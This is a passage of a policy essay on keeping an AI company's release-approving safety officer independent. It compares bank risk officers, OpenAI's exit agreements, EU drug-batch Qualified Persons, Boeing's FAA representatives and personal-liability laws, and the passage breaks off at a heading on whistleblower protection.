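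One of the six measures was the risk officer's pay, excluding shares and options, relative to the chief executive's. On its own, this measure had no statistically significant link with risk once Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time. During the crisis, smaller losses on the worst days were associated mainly with an active and experienced board committee. The pay measure was also crude, because companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. The risk officer was one of them in only about a fifth of cases, so Ellul and Yerramilli estimated the rest.

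Evidence from subprime mortgages also supports paying risk managers well. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found that stronger risk departments partly offset lenders' temptation to issue bad loans. Lenders had fewer defaults when the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' total pay, which the study used to measure the manager's power. Careful lenders may simply value their risk managers more, but the finding is at least a reason not to pay an AI safety officer far less than the executives the officer has to refuse.

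The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. It found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one method found weak evidence that the officer increased it.

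The law didn't give these officers a veto, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues didn't examine how banks paid them. Their result mainly suggests that creating the post does little by itself.

The evidence on internal auditors and company lawyers is thinner. In a 2001 experiment by Todd DeZoort and colleagues, external auditors considered internal auditors who could earn incentive pay less objective. The experiment didn't test whether the pay changed how internal auditors behaved. Justin Hopkins and colleagues found in 2015 that US companies with highly paid general counsel, their top lawyers, had more aggressive accounting, although these lawyers seemed to prevent outright violations of the rules. An AI safety officer might likewise refuse clear breaches but give way on borderline cases, and there will be many of those under rules as vague as Anthropic's.

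None of this research covers people who could block a company's main product. Banks lose money often enough for researchers to compare them, but an AI company could go years without a catastrophe no matter how it paid its safety officer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used equity to keep people quiet after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April, refused to sign. He said this put about $1.7 million at risk, most of what he owned.

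Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to do so and carried Altman's signature. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales where they could sell their equity for cash. Because the company wasn't listed on a stock market, equity that couldn't be sold at these sales was worth little in practice.

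Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company. In June it said that former and current staff would have equal access to share sales. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI companies from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It doesn't give the same protection to staff who talk to journalists.

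A threat like OpenAI's can work even if the company never carries it out, because few people will risk most of their savings on the chance that it won't. A safety officer's contract should therefore guarantee that the officer keeps vested pay, whatever they later say about the company, and has the same right to sell shares as everyone else.

### Dependence on a small industry

An officer who owned no shares would still depend on the industry for work. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an officer known for blocking releases may struggle to get a senior job at any of them. Universities, nonprofits and government testing centers might gladly hire that officer, but they would pay much less and usually offer less access to new models.

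Jan Leike's experience is encouraging, since Anthropic hired him within weeks of his public resignation from OpenAI. But Leike was a well-known researcher, and he had not blocked any of OpenAI's products. A safety officer who had cost an employer hundreds of millions of dollars by blocking a product might find it harder to get another job.

The officer's friends may also lose money if the officer refuses. If Anthropic's share price fell by 5%, employees who together hold $232 billion in equity would lose $11.6 billion, or about $2.2 million each on average. The officer may have worked with these people for years and may live with one of them. Conflict-of-interest law for US federal officials treats a spouse's investments as the official's own, and an AI company could do the same, but it can't do much about friends' investments.

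The hope of promotion creates a similar problem. An officer who wants to run research one day has a reason not to antagonize the people who run it now. The director of Naval Reactors is normally near the end of a naval career and has less to gain from pleasing anyone, but a good AI safety officer might be 35 and have decades of work ahead.

Anthropic's listing may have made some of its staff more independent. Palazzolo asks whether newly rich employees will leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, and people with enough money to leave can also risk annoying their employer. The best-placed officer would therefore be someone who is already wealthy but no longer has that wealth invested in the company.

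### What the remedies would cost in recruitment

Special pay rules already apply to banks' control functions, the departments that handle risk, compliance and internal audit. Under the Basel principles, a bank should set pay for staff in these departments independently of the business lines they oversee, and judge them mainly on their own objectives. EU law also requires the board's remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Large banks in the EU must spread at least 40% of a senior employee's bonus over four years or more, and pay at least half of it in shares or similar instruments.

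These rules would do less to keep an officer independent at an AI company. A bank's risk officer can be independent of the mortgage department and still own shares in the whole bank. Anthropic and OpenAI each have essentially one line of business, so the value of their shares depends on the models the officer judges. Google and Microsoft are partial exceptions because they earn so much from other businesses.

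| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | New pay that depends on the share price | Shares the officer already owns | Moderate: candidates give up a possible fortune |
| Pay set by a board committee | The chief executive's power to punish a refusal through pay | Committee members' own shares | Very low |
| Deferred cash that acts like debt | The reward for a rising share price | A hold over the officer for whoever can cancel the payment | Moderate: candidates want more pay in return for the wait and the risk |
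| Divestment | The officer's existing stake | Colleagues' and friends' shares | High for founders and early employees |
| Guaranteed pay after dismissal | The fear of losing income | The company's ability to buy the officer out | None: it attracts candidates |
| Cooling-off period | The hope of moving to a product job or a competitor | Dependence on the present employer | High for people in mid-career |

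Anthropic could easily afford a salary large enough to replace the shares. If the 200,000 shares vested over four years, they would be worth about $4.4 million a year at the November price. Mowshowitz gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $4.4 million every 35 minutes. Candidates who expect the shares to triple would still feel underpaid, but a company might not want a safety officer who took the job because they expected the share price to rise.

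Divestment would be hardest on some of the best-qualified candidates, including Anthropic co-founders such as Jared Kaplan. A founder whose shares cost almost nothing could owe more than a third of the proceeds in federal and California taxes. Federal officials who have to sell can postpone their federal capital gains tax, but company officers can't. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, though a lower price would still leave less money for the causes they support. A company could let the founder advise and give the power to sign to someone without shares. Anthropic already intends the trustees who choose most of its directors to be financially disinterested.

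Deferred pay acts like debt if the company promises a fixed sum years ahead and the officer loses it if the company goes bankrupt first. The officer gains nothing from a higher share price but still wants the company to survive. An AI company can do enormous harm without going bankrupt, so the payment would also have to depend on the officer's conduct. The officer might lose it for approving a model on evidence the officer knew was false. A serious accident alone should not cancel the payment, because the officer would then have a reason to hide accidents. Management should not decide whether to cancel it, because that would give management the same power over the officer that OpenAI had over its former staff.

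Guaranteed pay after dismissal protects the officer better than it protects the position. In the earlier example of a disputed hold, each day of delay cost the company $20 million, so paying a dismissed officer the full $8.9 million in unvested shares would cost less than half a day's delay. The guarantee makes it easier for an officer to refuse to lift a hold, but the company may still see the payment as a cheap way to get its model released.

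A cooling-off period makes the most sense for jobs within the company. US law makes members of an outside audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job at the company they audited. An AI company could similarly promise not to move its safety officer into research or product management for two years after the term ends. Banning the officer from working for competitors would be much worse, because it would make the officer more afraid of losing the job. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally doesn't enforce such bans anyway.

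## Employees who already have legal power to refuse a release

The drug and aircraft industries already rely on employees to refuse to approve their own employers' products on the public's behalf, although a safety officer on a company's payroll is unlikely to be as independent as an admiral. In the EU, a drug company can't sell a batch of medicine until someone with the legal title of Qualified Person certifies it. In the US, Boeing employees certify aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation safety.

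### How a Qualified Person releases a batch

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a company licensed to manufacture medicines to have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. If its only Qualified Person quits, the company can't release anything until it finds another. Qualified license holders may take the role themselves, so the law doesn't always separate the owner from the person who certifies.

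The usual qualifications are a university course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, and two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. The company chooses its Qualified Person, but it can't appoint a loyal manager who has no knowledge of medicines.

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the detailed guidance on releasing batches, explains what this person has to check. Each batch must comply with the law, good manufacturing practice and the product's marketing authorization, which is the regulator's approval of the drug and specifies its ingredients, factories, production process and tests. A laboratory inside the EU must also retest most batches that come from outside the EU.

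Annex 16 lists 21 matters that the Qualified Person is responsible for but may delegate, such as factory audits and investigations of unexpected results. The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the company's license permits the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the certification is recorded in the register. The Qualified Person therefore depends heavily on other people's work, as an AI safety officer would, and has to keep checking that those people can be trusted.

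The Qualified Person then signs and dates a one-sentence statement that every manufacturing stage complied fully with the rules. The European Union requires the company to keep the register available to the regulator's agents for at least five years. If a batch later harms patients, investigators can quickly find out who approved it.

A Qualified Person has much less power over waivers than the AI proposal would give a safety officer. If something unexpected happens during production, the Qualified Person may certify the batch only if the batch meets all its registered specifications and an investigation concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. Changing a specification requires the regulator's approval, so managers have no reason to press the Qualified Person for a looser one.

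### If the Qualified Person refuses

A batch without a certificate stays in quarantine at the factory or another approved site. Annex 16 calls for safeguards, such as separate storage or a software lock, to keep it apart from stock that is ready for sale. Release therefore requires positive approval backed by a physical barrier, which the review board that Microsoft bypassed did not have.

The chief executive can't sign instead unless they are also a Qualified Person for that product. But the directive doesn't protect the Qualified Person from dismissal, which it leaves to national employment law. Annex 16 also doesn't forbid a company with several Qualified Persons from taking a batch that one has rejected to a more accommodating one. The register has to show who certified a batch, but it doesn't have to show who refused. The second person would be taking a considerable risk, however, because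 the batch's other records would probably reveal the problem.

EU countries must enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin, and national law determines any fines or criminal penalties. Suspension alone stops the person from practicing at any company, so a Qualified Person under pressure to sign may have more to fear from the regulator than from the employer.

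It is hard to tell how often Qualified Persons resist pressure, because a batch that never leaves quarantine causes no injuries and no recall. Their failures are easier to find. In July 2018 European regulators began recalling valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, because some of it contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The contamination probably began when a Chinese supplier changed its production process in 2012. Qualified Persons had the power to refuse the drug but certified it for years, because nobody expected NDMA and the routine tests didn't look for it.

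### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated some of its certification work to people in industry for more than 50 years. Manufacturers know their aircraft best, and the agency has never had enough staff to check everything itself. Before an airline can fly a new model, someone must determine that its design meets the safety rules. Someone must later inspect each finished aircraft and issue its airworthiness certificate. Inspecting finished aircraft resembles releasing a batch of medicine, while approving a design is closer to deciding whether to release a new AI model.

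The FAA used to appoint these people individually, even when they worked for a manufacturer, and each had a contact at the agency. Under a program it created in 2005, the FAA instead authorizes a company, which can choose the people itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 "authorized representatives". The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers, or one engineer for roughly every 62 representatives.

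Boeing also put managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer. An international review panel found that this kept representatives from raising concerns freely. One engineer who had worked under both systems recalled that under the old one, people knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought this check no longer existed.

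The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk work and handle anything new or critical to safety itself. For the 737 MAX, an updated version of Boeing's best-selling jet, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What the FAA never heard about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor had activated MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

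The House committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months investigating. They identified four cases in which Boeing's representatives approved or knew of something important that the FAA didn't hear about:

- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff had worried that calling it new could lead to more certification work and pilot training.
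- In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments but concluded that the design didn't violate any requirement.
- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the outcome "catastrophic".
- In 2017 a representative did not report that a warning about disagreeing sensors wasn't working on most 737 MAX aircraft.

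Boeing disputed the first case, telling the committee that its team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use only.

Boeing did not overrule a formal refusal in any of these cases. The representatives, or the colleagues who answered them, asked whether the design broke a rule. When they concluded that it didn't, no rule required them to tell the FAA about their worries. A draft FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the regulations.

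An AI safety officer with a veto could fail in the same way if the officer's only job were to confirm that a model had passed its required tests. The officer would also need a duty to report alarming results that don't cross any threshold, and the staff who run the tests would need a way to reach the officer directly.

The investigation also suggests that employees who refuse a release may not get outside support. It found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

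### Pressure on the people who sign

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the 737 MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39%, or about 200, said they had felt undue pressure, and four fifths of that group had felt it more than once. In addition, 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it.

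Roughly a third of the representatives answered, judging by the later figure of 1,500, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even if nobody else had felt pressure, 200 people would be more than one in eight of all representatives. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, emphasized to Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure, but that is little comfort if many of them were afraid to report it.

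The FAA's own staff also reported pressure. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, surveyed the agency's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, and only about a quarter responded (1,814 of 7,147). In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee complained that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". However, 71% of all respondents thought their immediate manager supported safety.

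In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over its treatment of representatives. The FAA alleged that employees in two units had reported to managers it had not approved for that role. It also accused managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant of pressing representatives to inspect an aircraft that wasn't ready, harassing them to work faster and threatening to replace them (Insurance Journal, 2020). One unit manager who complained of undue pressure was well qualified for a promotion but didn't get an interview.

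In one case, a supplier's technician had installed a light on an aircraft and marked the problem as solved. Anchorage Daily News (2020) reported that at least four senior Boeing managers came to make sure the aircraft got through on time. The inspectors acting for the FAA learned that the technician had worked without drawings or instructions, and they refused to sign, even after one manager became agitated and raised his voice. It probably helped that they could point to a simple rule. An AI safety officer who thinks a model seems slightly too deceptive would find it harder to refuse four senior managers.

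Boeing paid $1.21 million in 2021 to settle both cases, according to FAA.

### The 2020 law and what has happened since

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Companies that design aircraft still choose their own representatives, but the FAA now has to approve each new one. The law bars supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with a representative's work, and it raises the penalties for undue pressure. In response to the silence over MCAS, it also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features.

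The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had changed how it managed its representatives. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), which summarizes the panel's report, notes that the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation through salaries and furlough rankings. The Seattle Times' *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* (2024) reports that both Boeing and the FAA had also overruled findings by the employees who certify aircraft.

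The review panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). But in April 2024 the Office of Senator Cantwell warned that interference was still occurring. The FAA later documented a case between September 2023 and February 2024 in which a Boeing employee pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the representative had already found that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards. The FAA (2025) proposed fines of about $3.1 million for this and hundreds of other violations, some connected with a fuselage panel that blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

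The $3.1 million fine was the maximum the law allowed, but a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. Boeing paid it in January 2026, and the payment became public only when Reuters reported it, according to AVweb's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*. A fine that small, paid without publicity, gives a company only a weak financial reason not to interfere with its representatives. The FAA's stronger sanction is its power to take the work back.

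The FAA had used that power before, when it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The agency reported comparable findings from both, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates again from July 20, 2026. It had also renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years in May 2025 (FAA, 2026). The FAA had meanwhile raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

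Having Boeing's employees and the regulator alternate weeks was a good way to test whether the employees judge as strictly as the regulator. But the employees knew they were being compared, so they and their managers had a strong reason to behave well during the test. The test therefore can't show how they would respond to a late delivery in 2028.

The FAA has been more careful with new designs. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other critical areas (FAA (2026)). So it has returned the inspection of finished aircraft to Boeing but stayed closely involved in the kind of judgment that went wrong with MCAS.

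### Why the results may differ, and what AI shares

Qualified Persons may look better than Boeing's representatives partly because nobody has investigated them as thoroughly as Congress investigated Boeing. Valsartan also resembles MCAS in that both met the written requirements and were still dangerous. Even so, there are good reasons to expect Qualified Persons to withstand pressure better than Boeing's representatives, and inspectors of finished aircraft to withstand it better than people assessing new designs.

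| | Batch of medicine | Finished Boeing aircraft | New Boeing design | New AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Specifications approved by a regulator | Design approved by the FAA | Safety rules that may not anticipate a new system | Company rules that often call for judgment |
| Who signs | One Qualified Person | A representative or the FAA | Many representatives for parts of the design, then the FAA | Usually senior managers |
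| Outside check | Inspectors with access to the register | FAA inspectors | FAA engineers | No regulator that must approve a release |
| What a refusal delays | One batch | One aircraft | A whole model line | The company's next main product |
| Possible substitutes | Another Qualified Person | Another representative | Another representative | Anyone the company appoints |

AI companies could most easily copy the requirement that one person sign for the whole release, and they could give an officer that responsibility immediately. A Qualified Person who certifies a batch is responsible for all of it, even after relying on dozens of colleagues. At Boeing, several representatives each knew something about MCAS, but none had to decide whether the system as a whole was safe.

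Fixed specifications are much harder to copy because AI companies are still working out what to measure, but some checks could come close. If a company makes a small update to an approved model, it could rerun the same tests and let junior staff certify that the results stay within set limits. The officer would decide personally on new models and on any update outside those limits. This is roughly how the FAA now divides its work with Boeing.

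Both industries also have an outside regulator that can inspect the records and withdraw a license or an authorization. Employees can therefore tell an impatient manager that a false signature could hurt the company far more than a delay. The FAA's office for Boeing shows that the regulator also needs enough experts. An AI safety officer today could mostly warn managers about bad publicity, lawsuits and breaking the company's own policy.

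Companies in either industry can fairly easily replace a person who refuses. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and a large drug company may have many Qualified Persons. But the law requires a substitute to have the right qualifications or, for Boeing's newer representatives, the FAA's approval. No such rule applies to an AI safety officer, so the chief executive could appoint almost anyone. An AI company could reduce this danger by recording refusals as well as approvals, so that a successor who approved a model the previous officer had rejected would have to explain why.

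The biggest difference may be how much of a company's business a single refusal delays. At 47 aircraft a month, holding back one 737 MAX delays about 2% of a month's production. A frontier AI company releases only a few major models a year, so a refusal could delay nearly everything it planned to sell next. If representatives came under pressure over individual aircraft, an AI safety officer should expect far more pressure over a model.

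## Making a named person legally answerable

A safety officer under that much pressure would be in a stronger position if signing too early were illegal. A manager who is told that a model is too risky can look for someone who disagrees. But if the officer can say that signing would break the law, as a Qualified Person at a drug company already can, the manager has to take the objection seriously even without sharing the officer's view of the risk.

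But legal liability can also give a company someone to blame. After the 737 MAX crashes, US prosecutors charged none of the executives who had set the budget and schedule. The only person they charged was Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot who had dealt with the FAA about training. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that executives who knowingly endanger the public should personally face legal consequences. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A "developer" is usually a company, though, so such a law might not make any particular person liable.

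### Four existing regimes

Finance and food law offer four models, which differ most in what the authorities have to prove.

| Regime | Who answers | Duty | What the authorities must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime (2016) | Senior managers of financial firms | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their own area | The firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for that area, and the manager didn't take reasonable steps | Unlimited fine, ban or public censure |
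| Australia's Financial Accountability Regime (2024) | Registered directors and senior executives of financial firms | Act with honesty and care, and take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures | The executive fell short of these duties | Disqualification and loss of deferred bonuses |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Chief executive and finance chief of a listed company | Certify the company's financial reports | For a crime, that the officer knew the report didn't comply | Up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
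| *United States v. Park* (1975) | Any manager with authority over a violation of food and drug law | Prevent violations or promptly correct them | A violation occurred and the manager had the power to prevent or correct it | Usually up to a year in prison, a fine, or both |

### Britain's senior managers

The British regime is the closest to what the AI proposal needs, because it covers the chief executive and the chief risk officer separately. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, so neither can easily claim that a problem belonged to the other. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped that rule before it took effect. A separate criminal offense covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail and carries up to seven years in prison, but nobody is known to have been convicted of it.

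Enforcement has been sparse. In early 2021 the consultancy Bovill reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had opened 34 investigations into senior managers in about five years, only one of which had ended in a penalty. In that case, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

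The case most like an AI release is the bank TSB's move to a new computer system in April 2018, which left many customers unable to get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks alongside the FCA, fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking it well enough. An AI safety officer who accepted the research team's word about a model would make the same mistake. But the fine came five years after the move, and an AI company releasing a major model every 110 days would have released about 16 more by then.

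The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said it had improved individual behavior. This is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, but it does suggest that managers noticed the regime despite the small number of cases.

The government now wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports on a consultation that began in July 2025 and drew 58 responses. Many of the complaints were about the regime's lower tier, under which firms certify every year that staff below senior level are fit for their jobs. Large firms described thousands of assessments, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality. Many of these respondents were firms that bear the cost, but the complaint is plausible. If an AI company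 made dozens of people sign for each model, most of the signatures would probably mean very little.

The HM Treasury package would remove that tier from the statute, let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval, and leave the details of responsibility statements to the regulators. Senior managers would remain personally accountable. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) made a first set of smaller changes, most of which took effect in April 2026. According to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), further reductions depend on new legislation.

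Waiting for approval can also delay an appointment. According to its latest published figures, the FCA decided 94.7% of applications within two months. Two months without a safety officer could stop an AI company's releases, which is another reason to have an approved deputy ready.

### Australia, Sarbanes-Oxley and *Park*

Australia holds executives accountable more through their pay and careers than through fines. Financial firms must generally hold back at least 40% of an executive's bonus for four years or more and cut it if the executive fails in their duties. Executives face personal fines mainly when they were involved in a violation by the company.

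An earlier version of the regime, which covered only banks, had a disappointing first test. The bank Westpac admitted more than 23 million breaches of money-laundering law, but in 2021 the banking regulator closed its investigation without finding a breach of the accountability rules. Many of the failures predated those rules. The present regime has covered banks only since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025, so it is too early to judge.

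Under Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, chief executives and chief financial officers must certify their companies' financial reports. Many chief executives responded by asking the managers below them to sign similar statements, which they rely on when they certify. This makes managers throughout the company afraid of signing a false statement, but it also gives the chief executive a defense. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification, argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. The jury acquitted him in 2005.

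The law seems to have changed companies' behavior, though not entirely in the way Congress wanted. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounting less after the law passed, but did more to flatter their results in other ways, such as cutting research spending, which a certificate doesn't cover. The three researchers couldn't separate the effect of the signature from that of everything else that changed after Enron. If an AI officer had to certify only a list of tests, the company might similarly shift its risk-taking to areas the tests didn't cover.

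Sarbanes-Oxley also provides some evidence on recruitment. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found in 2009 that directors' pay rose after the law and their liability insurance premiums more than doubled. Companies still filled their boards, but with fewer serving executives and more lawyers and retired people. The study covered part-time directors, and no comparable study covers people who could halt a product. It suggests that an AI company could find someone to accept the risk by paying more, but perhaps not the person it wanted most.

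The fourth regime came from the prosecution of John Park, who ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, and found them again after Park had received a warning and assigned the problem to subordinates. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation. Prosecutors didn't need to prove that he meant any harm.

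Later defendants have received harsher sentences. Two executives of an egg company were sentenced to three months in jail after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. But such prosecutions are rare, and there is no good evidence on how much the doctrine changes what managers do.

The *Park* decision also recognized a defense for managers who were "powerless" to prevent the violation, in line with the principle that liability must match power. An AI safety officer who could only advise would have a strong defense, but the executive who ignored the advice would not.

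### Which standard suits a safety officer

If an officer can be convicted only for knowing misconduct, as Tsetis proposes for executives, the officer has a reason not to ask for a test that might go badly. A rule like *Park*'s, which doesn't require proof of knowledge, removes that reason. But under such a rule a conscientious officer could be convicted over a danger that nobody knew how to detect, and few good candidates would take the job on those terms.

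A duty to take reasonable steps seems the best fit. An officer who ordered sensible tests, checked the results and wrote down the reasons would not be liable even if the model later caused harm, while one who signed without checking could be penalized even if nothing happened. It is important to cover careless approvals that cause no harm, because a law that applied only after a catastrophe would probably never be used, or would be used too late.

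A fine would probably do little to offset an officer's financial incentive to sign. In the earlier example, refusing a model cost an officer with Anthropic shares about $1.8 million. If signing too early carried a 1% chance of a fine, the fine would have to be about $178 million to outweigh that loss. No regulator would fine an employee that much. A ban from the industry or a prison sentence might be enough, but taking away the shares would be easier.

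Liability probably helps most by giving the officer an argument to use in meetings. The argument is stronger if liability also covers anyone who pressures the officer to sign, because the manager then has something to lose too.

### What the AI laws require

None of the main AI laws gives an officer this argument directly. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and all three penalize the company. The Illinois entries below follow the engrossed bill, except for the penalties, which come from the signed law.

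| Law | Must the company name someone? | Must an individual sign? | Whom can the law penalize? | Specific protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | No | The company, up to $1 million per violation | Yes, for safety employees |
| New York RAISE Act | Only three contact people | No | The company, up to $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Contact people; auditors also assess the senior staff in charge | Only the outside lead auditor | The company, up to $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | Yes, for safety employees |
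| EU AI Act and code of practice | A representative in the EU, for foreign companies; the code also assigns internal roles | No | The company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, through the EU's whistleblower directive |

$1 million is about eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks, and an officer could use that. If the framework states that no model goes into use without the officer's signature, bypassing the officer breaks state law. The officer could then say "the company would be breaking the law", which is nearly as good. However, the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

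New York came closer to naming a responsible person in the original RAISE Act, which required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, forbade them to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million. The amendments of March 2026 removed all of these provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The remaining contact people only have to receive inquiries. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for a disaster. That clause doesn't single out employees, but a company could use it to shift blame onto one.

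New York appears to be preparing to enforce what is left of the RAISE Act. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois has the most promising provision for a safety officer. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires outside auditors to assess a developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for following the rules. An auditor could therefore report that a company appointed a safety lead but gave that person no power. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed law includes annual audits, starting in 2028.

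The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who may be a person or a firm. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the act must resign and inform the EU's AI Office. This duty is unusual, but the representative has no say over training or release. The code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, asks companies to decide who is responsible for the most serious risks, who monitors them and who checks them, but it attaches no personal penalty to any of these roles.

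California had already considered requiring a personal signature in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would also have required the signer to explain how they had verified compliance and assess whether the company's safety rules might be insufficient. An earlier draft, which LegiPlex summarizes, put the certification under penalty of perjury. The signer would thus have been an executive with power over the product, but an annual statement would have come after most release decisions.

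*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 federal proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. It calls this "direct accountability" but specifies no personal penalty and gives the officer no right to refuse a release. If Congress added a penalty without that right, the officer could be punished for a release they had no power to stop, and nobody sensible should take the job on those terms.

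### Protection for staff who report a danger

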